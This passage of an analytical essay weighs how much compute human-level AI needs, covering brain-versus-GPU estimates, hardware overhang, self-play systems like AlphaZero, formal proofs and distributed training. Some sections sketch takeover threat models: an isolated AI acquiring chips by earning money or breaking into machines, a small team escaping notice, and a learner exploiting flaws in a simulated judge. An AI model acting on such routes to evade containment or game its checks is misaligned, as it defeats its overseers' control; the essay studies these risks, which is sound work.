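Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied both neuroscience and GPU programming, thinks Byrnes's comparison goes wrong at an earlier step. Each neuron in the cortex connects to only a small fraction of the others, and few are active at once. A GPU reaches its advertised speed only on dense arithmetic, where it multiplies full tables of numbers even if most entries are zero. In the comments on Byrnes's 2023 post, Cannell estimated that a dense imitation of the brain would have to update 10^15 possible connections, most of them empty, 100 times a second, which takes 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought a program that skipped the zeros would instead be limited by memory traffic and would need about 100 RTX 4090s.

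Byrnes replied that nobody has to copy the brain's wiring. One pass forwards and backwards through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP. If the brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s and a tenth of the cortex handles language and concepts, that tenth uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP in the 0.3 seconds a thought might take. GPT-3 would then do ten times more thinking per operation, even though its storage is far more compact. Cannell recalculated and found the two roughly equal. He added that the brain had learned from perhaps 100 times less language.

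Equating one pass through GPT-3 with one thought is too imprecise for either calculation to settle much. The point about learning is a bigger problem for Byrnes. If people need the extra synapses to learn from so little experience, a compact program might be able to run a trained mind but not train one. Byrnes accepts that spare capacity helps with learning, because it lets a learner track many unlikely hypotheses in case one turns out to be true, but he guesses that this tracking involves less than 1 per cent of the brain's spikes.

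Cannell's own estimate of the compute needed for training is much higher. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he equates the brain's sparse activity to as much as 10^16 dense FLOP/s and multiplies by a learning period of 10^9 seconds, or 32 years. After allowing for the slow memory of GPUs, he arrives at 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4's training compute falls in the middle of that range. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he explains why GPT-4 and a person could need about the same training compute yet turn out so different. A developer can use a given amount of compute to train a huge model on one lifetime of experience, or a model 100 times smaller on far more experience. He estimates that GPT-4 may have trained on the equivalent of 1,000 human lifetimes of data.

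He also doubts that there is an undiscovered method that needs thousands of times less compute. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution produced similar brains in several distant lineages, and AI researchers then rediscovered the same general solution in neural networks. He compares this to an old Atari console, on which no programmer will ever run a modern game engine. Byrnes points out that existing kinds of neural network already differ in how much performance they get from the same compute. That is true and makes another improvement likely, but it is weak support for a factor of 1,000.

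### Why has nobody found it?

Companies have spent billions of dollars looking for better training methods, and one that cut the cost by 99.9 per cent would be worth a fortune. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions seldom turn up many years after they first became possible, but he gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize, which nobody has proved even though the proof may turn out to be short. His main reply is that the cortex works and nobody can explain how.

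The cortex is good evidence that a method exists, but not that people will find it all at once. In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that a crude version would come first. Even if it needed 1,000 times as much computing as a brain, somebody with a large cluster would run it, perhaps in combination with a language model, and it would already be useful. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He adds that although the core of a modern language model would fit into a 30-page guide, reaching today's results took years of work.

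Another commenter argued that evolution can only keep changes that help straight away. If the brain's method consists of, say, 20 separate innovations, each must have been useful when it appeared, so a partial copy should be useful too.

Byrnes replies that a partial copy would have to compete with language models. Few people would notice it until it did something language models could not, and by then it would be nearly complete. He says developers who got stuck could consult about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. In a note added in July 2026, he argued that the long series of efficiency gains in language models came from their reliance on data and compute, and that brain-like systems would not need to go through a similar series.

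Greenblatt has the stronger argument. Byrnes's case requires nearly every missing piece to be of little use without the others. Neural networks spent decades as a crude technique that improved as people ran it on bigger computers. They are a closer precedent than one reader's example of a copied steam engine, which may do nothing until the last part is in place. Greenblatt put the chance of Byrnes's scenario at about 3 per cent. He defined the scenario as a small team with less than the equivalent of 32 H100s going from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI.

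### Twenty years of learning on one card

If Byrnes is right about the hardware and an artificial learner needs as much experience as a 20-year-old has had, training it would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP (10^14 FLOP/s for 20 years, or about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds). That is roughly a three-hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

One RTX 4090 running continuously at full speed would need about 24 years to do this, slightly longer than a human childhood, because the card is slightly slower than the assumed brain. A thousand cards would need about nine days if they shared the work perfectly. The same calculation with Cannell's estimates gives much longer times.

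| Assumed training compute | One card | 1,000 cards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^22 FLOP (10^14 FLOP/s for 20 years) | 24 years | 9 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (Cannell's low figure) | about 380 years | about 4.5 months |
| 10^26 FLOP (Cannell's high figure) | about 38,000 years | about 38 years |

Byrnes expects training on a single card to take "many months". Cutting 24 years to ten months, for example, would require about 30 times less computing than the first row's total. He could defend that saving, since he considers 10^14 an upper bound and thinks people spend much of their early lives in ways a developer would find inefficient. He also does not expect researchers to limit themselves to one gaming card, and he thinks training on ten H100s would take a couple of weeks. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, ten H100s would take about ten weeks to perform the first row's total, so he would need only about a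 fivefold saving.

The nine-day figure holds only if the learner can also get through 20 years of experience in nine days, more than 800 times faster than a person would. Stored text can be supplied as fast as the processors can handle it. A simulated world can also run fast, though it takes more computing. But more processors don't make a real ball fall faster, and a farmer who tries a new crop still has to wait until harvest to see whether it worked.

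Developers can get around part of this by running many learners at once. A thousand robots that each practise for a week collect about 19 years of experience between them, and Byrnes lists merging what different copies have learned as one advantage an AI would have over people. This should work well for a skill such as picking up cups, where each attempt is short and the copies can pool their results. It works less well when each lesson depends on the outcome of the one before. For example, a thousand people who each spend their first week in a job don't learn what one person learns over a career. If the longest chain of dependent lessons takes two years in the real world, training takes at least two years, however many processors the developer buys.

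Nothing in the brain's example suggests that such contact is unnecessary. Every human brain that reached adult ability had a body and other people around it, and from birth it acted on the world and saw the results. Byrnes uses Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created though nobody had taught them a language with a grammar, to show that brains do more than imitate. The example also shows that brains can manage without much stored language, but the children still needed a live interface, because they invented the language by signing to each other.

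The brain is therefore evidence that intelligence can run on modest hardware, but not that it can develop in isolation. How much contact with the world an artificial learner would need depends on what it has to learn. Byrnes imagines a superintelligence that knows nothing about cryptocurrency, spends a day reading about it and experimenting with the code, and becomes a world expert. That seems reasonable, because nearly everything there is to know about how cryptocurrency works is already text or software. Learning to run a hospital this way would be much harder.

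### Two million minds or two thousand

If human-level thinking needs as little hardware as Byrnes believes, the world already has an enormous surplus of chips. Suppose a company with 200,000 chips, each running at 10^15 FLOP/s, discovers the method tomorrow. Dividing its total of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s by the computing each human-speed mind uses gives the number of minds it could run at once. The last column applies the same division to all the AI chips in the world, estimated at about 20 million H100 equivalents.

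| FLOP/s for each mind | Minds on 200,000 chips | Minds on the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2 million | 200 million |
| 10^15 | 200,000 | 20 million |
| 10^17 | 2,000 | 200,000 |

This is a hardware overhang, and it is a thousand times larger in the top row than in the bottom one. The company gains the equivalent of a large research laboratory running around the clock in the bottom row, while in the top row it gains, without having to buy any more chips, a workforce the size of a big city's population.

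Memory limits could lower these numbers. Cannell estimates that the brain stores about 10 terabytes and a high-end GPU holds 100 gigabytes, so one mind would occupy 100 chips and the cluster would hold 2,000 minds, even if each needed little computation. Identical copies could save space by sharing one set of stored connections, but they would gradually need more storage of their own if they went on learning separately.

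The overhang also depends on how efficient the first working version is. If the efficient method needs 10^14 FLOP/s and the first version needs 1,000 times as much, as Greenblatt suggests it might, the company starts in the bottom row of the table. It moves up as its engineers, or the minds themselves, improve the software, and each tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies the workforce by ten. If these improvements take years, outsiders have time to notice. Byrnes expects developers to make the easy efficiency gains early, while the method still looks unimpressive, in which case the company would start near the top.

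According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argues that a larger overhang of spare hardware would make an intelligence explosion faster and leave people less opportunity to respond. It would also be harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach. Small projects would have a better chance of winning, and he expects them to take less care over safety. More hardware would also favour brute-force methods that their makers understand less well.

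Some people, including OpenAI head Sam Altman in 2023, have argued that it would be safer to invent AGI early, before the surplus of hardware grows. Byrnes thinks it is too late for that, because the world's gaming PCs already provide more than enough hardware. His conclusion follows if a mind needs 10^14 FLOP/s. If it needs 10^17, each mind would take 100 of the best chips, so the number of chips in the world when AGI is invented would still make a large difference.

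A hardware overhang only helps those who can access the hardware. A team in a basement with one gaming card could run one mind at about human speed, and to run a second it would have to buy, rent or steal another card. Cannell estimated in 2023 that only about a tenth of the top GPUs were available to rent at any time, and that renting all of them would cost more than a million dollars an hour. The AI might earn the money or break into other people's machines, but either would require a connection to the world. A system on a few processors in a sealed room cannot use the surplus, so the fastest version of the closed-room scenario requires somebody to give the system outside access.

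Cannell used the limited stock of chips to argue against an explosion within days. He counted fewer than a million high-end GPUs and calculated that together they would need about a day to train one new system at his upper figure of 10^26 FLOP. He noted that hardware growth would change this estimate. Today's stock could in theory complete the same training run in under an hour and a half, if anyone could gather all the chips and make them work together.

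### Who could build it, and who would notice

Byrnes expects the new method to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in at most two years, and possibly in no time at all. The usual signs of progress would be missing because a group that needs only ten H100s does not have to raise billions from investors, so it has little reason to release an early product. Its engineers would rather spend their time improving the next version. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once the method is known, so he expects little from rules that track large data centres.

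Cannell's and Byrnes's estimates of the training requirement differ by a factor of more than a thousand at the extremes, but neither would limit training to a handful of giant firms. A commenter on the same post estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, the 20-year childhood in the example above would cost about $40,000. Cannell's low figure would cost about $700,000, which many companies and universities could afford. His high figure would cost nearly $70 million, which would rule out most universities but not a well-funded start-up.

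Warning time depends more on who is right. If the first advanced AI needs a large cluster, its owner will probably have investors, customers and several hundred employees, some of whom will talk about it. If it needs ten chips, the only early sign may be a little-read paper.

Both estimates also leave out the search for the method. A child's brain learns with a design that evolution took an enormous number of lifetimes to produce. Researchers can probably search far more efficiently, since they can read about the brain, borrow from existing AI and abandon bad ideas early. But they may still go through thousands of failed training runs before one succeeds. At $40,000 each, a thousand failures would cost $40 million, so someone working in a basement would need a wealthy backer.

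## AlphaZero and other systems that learned without the world

Board games provide the clearest evidence that a machine can learn a difficult skill in isolation. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented two programs that played far better than people without studying any human games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go, and AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Researchers have since applied the same idea to programming and mathematics.

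### How self-play works

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that looks at a board position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of who will win. The network starts with random settings, so at first it plays at random. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop that improves it:

1. The network proposes moves by giving each one a probability.
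2. A tree search improves on the proposals. The program tries out moves and replies on an imaginary board and asks the network to judge the positions they lead to. It does this 1,600 times per move, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and returns most often to the lines that look best. The share of tries each move receives becomes a new and usually better set of probabilities.
3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the winner. The result labels every position in the game as won or lost for the player whose turn it was.
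4. Training adjusts the network so that its proposals move closer to what the search preferred, and its estimates closer to the actual results.

Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 10 per cent, and the search raises this to 40 per cent after looking ahead. Training then moves the network's probability towards 40 per cent. The next search starts from a better guess and can use its 1,600 tries on moves that are harder to judge.

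Training reduces (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here v is the result the network predicted and z is the actual result, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The network's move probabilities are p, and the search's are π. The first term shrinks as the predictions improve, and the second shrinks as the network's move probabilities get closer to the search's.

AlphaGo Zero also tested each new version in 400 games against the best one so far, and the new version took over only if it won more than 55 per cent of them. Whichever version was kept then played 25,000 games against itself to produce the next batch of training data. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually.

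The programmers did supply some knowledge. They gave AlphaGo Zero the exact rules, including the legal moves and the scoring, and built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board produces an equivalent position. They borrowed the network's design from image recognition and tuned the search using an earlier training run. After that, the program needed no further outside input.

### Thousands of chips to learn, four to play

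AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting version won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

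DeepMind used 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers to adjust the network, but generating the games was a separate and much larger job. If a game lasts about 200 moves, playing 4.9 million games one at a time at 0.4 seconds per move would take about 12 years. To finish in three days, DeepMind had to play about 1,500 games at once.

The finished AlphaGo Zero played on one machine with four TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee had needed 48. Even without search, when it played the network's first choice, it was nearly as strong as an early AlphaGo that ran on 176 GPUs and beat the European champion. The network alone rated 3,055 on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, and the early AlphaGo rated 3,144. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185.

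Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that they used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate AlphaZero's self-play games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train its network. They trained separate copies for chess, shogi and Go, with almost identical settings.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
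| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Time to overtake an earlier program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |
| AlphaZero's result over 100 games | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero also played on four TPUs, so it needed more than 1,200 times as many chips to learn as to play. Stockfish, a leading chess program, examined 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined only 80,000 but did far more arithmetic on each one.

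A patient developer could have used fewer chips. Generating the chess games took 5,000 chips nine hours, or 45,000 chip-hours. Four equally fast chips would have done that work in about 15 months, and the same work for Go in nearly five years. The large cluster mattered because it cut the time from a year or more to hours, which let DeepMind see what had gone wrong and try again. An outsider would have seen none of this, since the games took place inside Google's own data centres and the company chose when to announce the results.

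### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, but Hanson expected progress to come from many firms, each adding specialised parts and knowledge of its own field, so that no project would get far ahead.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. DeepMind discarded the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and produced a stronger player. It also did this without a market for Go components. In about two years, Go programs had gone from not coming close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human level. Yudkowsky had expected recursive self-improvement to produce jumps like this, but DeepMind got one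 by simplifying the design.

One of the paper's results supports his point about human knowledge. DeepMind trained a second network of the same design on games between strong human players. This network improved faster at first and was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training and ended up stronger.

Hanson replied that he had never denied simple tools could be superhuman at particular jobs. Computers have long sorted lists and fitted lines to data better than people can. He accepted AlphaGo Zero as a new tool of this kind, but saw no reason to think it was the last one needed. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of any system that could do tasks as varied as those in the world economy. He thought one more simple tool was almost no evidence about whether a small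 team could overtake everybody else across all those tasks.

Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. He suggested that Hanson's side could now fall back on the claim that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast learner cannot pick up quickly. He thought relying on this claim was dangerous, because the world would end if it were false.

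AlphaGo Zero isn't a test of that claim, because the rules of Go contain everything a player needs to know. I.J. Good's ultraintelligent machine would also have to learn about proteins, customers and armies. Yudkowsky was right that human expertise can be unnecessary and that progress can be abrupt, but in 2017 Hanson had the better argument about breadth. One reader of the exchange said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI systems kept gaining ability for years without becoming more complicated. Large language models have since provided much of that evidence, although they first learn from human text, which is the accumulated knowledge that Hanson thought so important.

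### Programming problems without a teacher

A Go program never runs out of practice because it can always play against itself, but a program learning to reason about code needs a supply of problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own problems and used Python, a common programming language, to check the answers.

Each problem has a program, an input and an output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. For instance, the model might propose a program that reverses a word, with the input "lamp". Python runs the program and records "pmal" as the correct output. The model then has to predict that output without running the program, and it earns a reward only if it is right.

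The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. It attempts each problem several times. If it always succeeds or always fails, the reward is zero. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the success rate, so it is 0.75 for a problem solved in two of eight attempts. This pushes the model towards problems at the edge of its ability, much as a self-play opponent gets stronger at the same pace as the learner.

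The training began with one example, a program that returns its input, but could have started without it. The best 7-billion-parameter version (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network) raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although all the practice problems were about code. The best comparable model scored 48.6 on average after training on 57,000 problems that people had selected.

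But the "zero" in the title refers only to this second stage of training. Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, models that Alibaba and Meta had already trained on huge collections of human text and code. The 40.2 points came from that earlier training, and self-play added about ten. Larger models also gained more from self-play. A model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. Unlike AlphaZero, which started with random numbers, this method needs a model that can already write a working program.

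The verifier also limited what the model could practise. To keep checking simple, the researchers accepted only programs that give the same output every time, which ruled out programs with random output. They also banned certain Python packages that could have damaged the computer running the code.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians used to act as something like a verifier for one another's proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented attempts at ten research-level problems and noted that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review. A model can produce proofs much faster than experts can read them.

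A proof assistant such as Lean removes most of this bottleneck. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the software checks that each step follows from the definitions and from results already proved. The word "sorry" in the file marks a gap in the proof. Experts still have to confirm that the formal theorem means what the author claims, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

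In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on problems including two set by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model produced the arguments. According to Quartz (2026), each problem had been open for at least ten years, and the ten Lean proofs contain no "sorry", the placeholder Lean uses for a missing proof. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

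Finding the arguments took little computing. OpenAI put the cost at roughly $2,000 at the prices it charged for an earlier model, according to a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The wording suggests that this was the total for all ten problems, but Willison (2026) read it as the cost of each. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. The $2,000 does not include training Astra, which is a large language model and so learned first from stored human writing. OpenAI has not published a full list of that writing.

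On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, written by a model it has not made public. Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). As of 7 October, mathematicians have had only a day to look at the results, so those without a Lean proof are best treated as unverified.

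These results show that a model can do new mathematics without running an experiment or asking anyone a question. They are weaker evidence about how it learned to do so. In OpenAI's account of the August results, the model found each argument, then formalised it in Lean to check it. For the model to have learned from Lean, Lean would have had to score its attempts during training, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero.

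### How far can a tiny network go?

Astra and AlphaZero both needed a lot of hardware to train. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) instead built a small model, the Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters and two layers. She tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

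The network keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. It revises the notes six times, then uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. Because the same small network performs every step, it gets some of the benefit of a very deep network without storing one.

Training for ARC-AGI took about three days on four H100s. At full speed, those chips would do about 10^21 FLOP in that time, or one twenty-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. The model solved 44.6 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2. In the same comparison, the language model DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8 and 1.3 per cent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of a contest based on these puzzles, lists the work as winning the contest's first prize for papers.

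Large models have since scored much higher. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In the 2025 comparison, a system built on Grok 4 had already reached 79.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The scores are only roughly comparable, because Jolicoeur-Martineau used the public puzzles.

The tiny model is also very narrow. It learned from existing puzzles with known answers and did not create its own. To get more training data from them, she made 1,000 altered copies of each ARC-AGI puzzle by swapping colours and moving, turning or flipping the grids. One version solved 87.4 per cent of a set of extremely hard Sudokus but no mazes. The version that could solve mazes solved only 74.7 per cent of the Sudokus. Adding layers made the results worse, probably because there was too little data.

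This result gives Byrnes's view some support, because a new design beat much larger models with a tiny fraction of their hardware. But he needs a small system that can learn almost anything, and this one has to be redesigned to go from Sudokus to mazes. The result is evidence that large language models were wasteful at one kind of puzzle in 2025, but it provides little evidence about whether one gaming card could train an AI to do a scientist's work.

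### When a verifier can replace the world

AlphaZero could learn chess without a connection to the world because the rules contained everything that mattered about the game. They served as an exact simulator, which showed what would happen after any move, and as a verifier, which determined who had won. Python served both purposes for Absolute Zero. A system developed in isolation can go beyond its stored data when its developer has a similar substitute for the world and the system gets some answers right from the start.

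Go meets the second requirement automatically because one player wins even when both play at random, so the network learns something from the first game. A random string of symbols is almost never a valid proof, so a beginner would learn little mathematics even from a billion failed attempts. This is probably why systems for code and mathematics begin with human text. Even then, some problems stay out of reach. A computer can check the prime factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, but nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer.

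An isolated system is well suited to writing a faster program to sort a list of names, because it can check whether the program works as well as anyone outside could. It can write a version, run it on a million lists, check that every list comes out in order and measure the time. More computers let it test more versions at once. It may miss a fault that appears only on very unusual lists, but it could look for a formal proof that rules out such faults.

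By contrast, a system planning school lunches can check the price and the vitamins, but somebody has to serve the lentils to find out whether children will eat them. The system could build simulated children from records of past lunches. But if it tried a million menus on them, it would probably find one that exploits a mistake in the simulation, such as a dish nobody has ever served that the simulated children love. Zhao and colleagues used a code executor partly because learned judges are prone to being exploited in this way.

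Isolating a system from the internet is therefore a poor safeguard against dangerous skills that it can practise offline, such as breaking ciphers. The system can attack a copy of a cipher and see at once whether it has recovered the message. Willison mentions that Anthropic had used its Claude model to discover cryptographic weaknesses, at a cost of $100,000 in computing. Isolation would stop such a system from using an attack on anyone else's computer, but it could still learn how to make one.

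## Large language models, trained on many chips and mostly on stored text

Absolute Zero and Astra both relied on a large language model. Making such a model takes far more computing than AlphaZero needed, but most of the work requires no contact with the world.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a simplified account of how large language models are trained. A developer builds a large computer and uses it to train a model to predict a huge body of stored data, then applies other methods, such as reinforcement learning, to draw out particular abilities.

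### Predicting stored text

The prediction stage is called pretraining. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every possible next token. After "The recipe calls for two cups of", it might give "flour" 30 per cent and "gravel" almost nothing. Training then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. Nobody has to mark the model's work, because the text contains the answers. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, facts and even some arithmetic, since a model that can do a sum is better at predicting the last line of its working.

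Developers measure progress by the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. OpenAI calls this average log-perplexity and calculates it on text the model did not train on, here OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37 per cent to 40 and then 47 per cent.

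The dataset is complete before training starts, so a developer could disconnect the cluster from the internet for the months of pretraining. The model would have no information about events after the dataset was completed, but it would still gain all the abilities that come from the text.

### Practising on tasks

During reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a verifier or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The task might be to fix a broken program that comes with a set of tests. The model edits the program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. The model acts and sees results, but everything happens in software on the developer's own machines, so this is still isolated development.

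Training on a task that includes a web browser involves a live interface if the browser opens real websites, but it stays isolated if the browser shows saved copies. Outsiders usually can't tell from a finished product which kind of browser its developer used.

The stages of training after pretraining have become very important. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar log-perplexity although they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from these later stages, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

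| Stage | Hardware | Contact with the world |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Thousands to more than 100,000 accelerators for months | None |
| Reinforcement learning on code or mathematics | Many accelerators, though public totals are scarce | None if the tools run on the developer's machines |
| Reinforcement learning with a browser | As above | A live interface if the browser opens real websites |
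| Running one copy | From one gaming card to several servers | None to answer a question from memory, but a live interface to act |

Developers also learn from how customers use their products, which some people consider essential for the most valuable skills.

### How many chips it takes

Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the hardware OpenAI used and the length of the run. The same list gives 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3. Epoch AI's largest estimate for any run is about 5 × 10^26, for Grok 4. It also reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

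Someone has probably used more compute by now. A forum discussion, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, suggests 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a recent model, "probably Mythos 5" from Anthropic. This is a guess, because developers now publish few of the details needed to check it. When Epoch AI infers compute from test scores alone, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

These totals translate roughly into numbers of chips. An H100 running for 100 days at 40 per cent of its top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. At that rate, GPT-4's total would need about 6,000 chips for 100 days, and Grok 4's would need about 145,000. A longer run would need fewer chips. According to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and growth could slow after 2027 if developers stop extending them. Developers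 could compensate by building clusters faster or spreading one run over several clusters.

### Why the chips exchange results

Spreading out a training run is difficult because the chips constantly depend on one another. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. From that text it computes a gradient, a list of how each number in the network should change. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same change, so they start the next step with identical copies. Without the averaging, they would end up with many different models, each trained on only a fraction of the text.

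A big model also has to be split across chips. One trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least 25 chips. The chips have to pass intermediate results to each other during every prediction. Dividing the work would have been easier in Leitl's proposed machine, because each block of cells needed data only from the edges of its neighbours.

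Averaging gradients between distant sites is slow. A model with 12 billion parameters has a gradient of about 24 gigabytes, which takes 38 seconds to send over a link of 5 gigabits a second. If the chips need only a few seconds to compute each step, they will be idle most of the time.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a remedy in 2023 called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea back to federated learning, in which many people's devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central computer. DiLoCo works like this:

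1. Every site receives a copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, such as 100.
3. Each site calculates how far every number in its copy has moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites average these movements, use the average to update the shared model, and begin the next round from the result.

With 100 steps in each round, the sites exchange data a hundredth as often. But the copies of the model diverge during a round, so their average may be worse than the model a single cluster would have produced. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* treats this loss of quality as DiLoCo's central limitation, though it cites earlier work in which DiLoCo matched or beat ordinary training with the same compute.

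*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents a newer version of DiLoCo. According to a summary in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), its developers trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. They used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary synchronised training and matched the quality of a model trained in one data centre. If a site fails, the run loses only that site's work from the current round. Sites can also use different generations of chips. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the sites' copies of the model differ slightly, so that computing has to wait for less of the communication.

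A 12-billion-parameter model is small by current standards. For a trillion parameters, one exchange at 5 gigabits a second would take about 53 minutes. A company can buy faster links between its data centres, but a volunteer with a home connection of 100 megabits a second would need almost two days, and would have no machine able to hold the model. Low-communication training is therefore much more useful to an organisation with several data centres than to a thousand hobbyists. It allows the chips to be split among several smaller buildings, which are harder to spot than one enormous one, but it doesn't reduce the total number of chips.

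The links between sites carry only changes to the model, so they don't give it a live connection to the world. A company could train a system at sites across a continent and still develop it in isolation.

### How fast the requirement falls

As algorithms become more efficient, training a model to a given ability takes less compute. Most estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 3 to 60 times.

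The lowest of these comes from Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They used language models released between 2012 and 2023 to fit a statistical model of how prediction error depends on parameters, data and date. If a later model predicts better than an earlier one with the same parameters and data, they attribute the improvement to better methods. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and a threefold estimate based on the falling cost of using open models.

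A later estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2025, was about sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers make such estimates by relating training compute, release date and scores on many tests, then calculating how quickly the compute needed for a given score falls. The post concedes that one of these statistical models made the clearly false assumption that all companies had equally good methods at any one time, and that correcting this might make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

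The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which considers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of many scores on a general index of ability, it finds the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before, and fits a line through them to show how fast the requirement fell. The median line gives a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted towards the lines the author trusts more gives 60-fold. He forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

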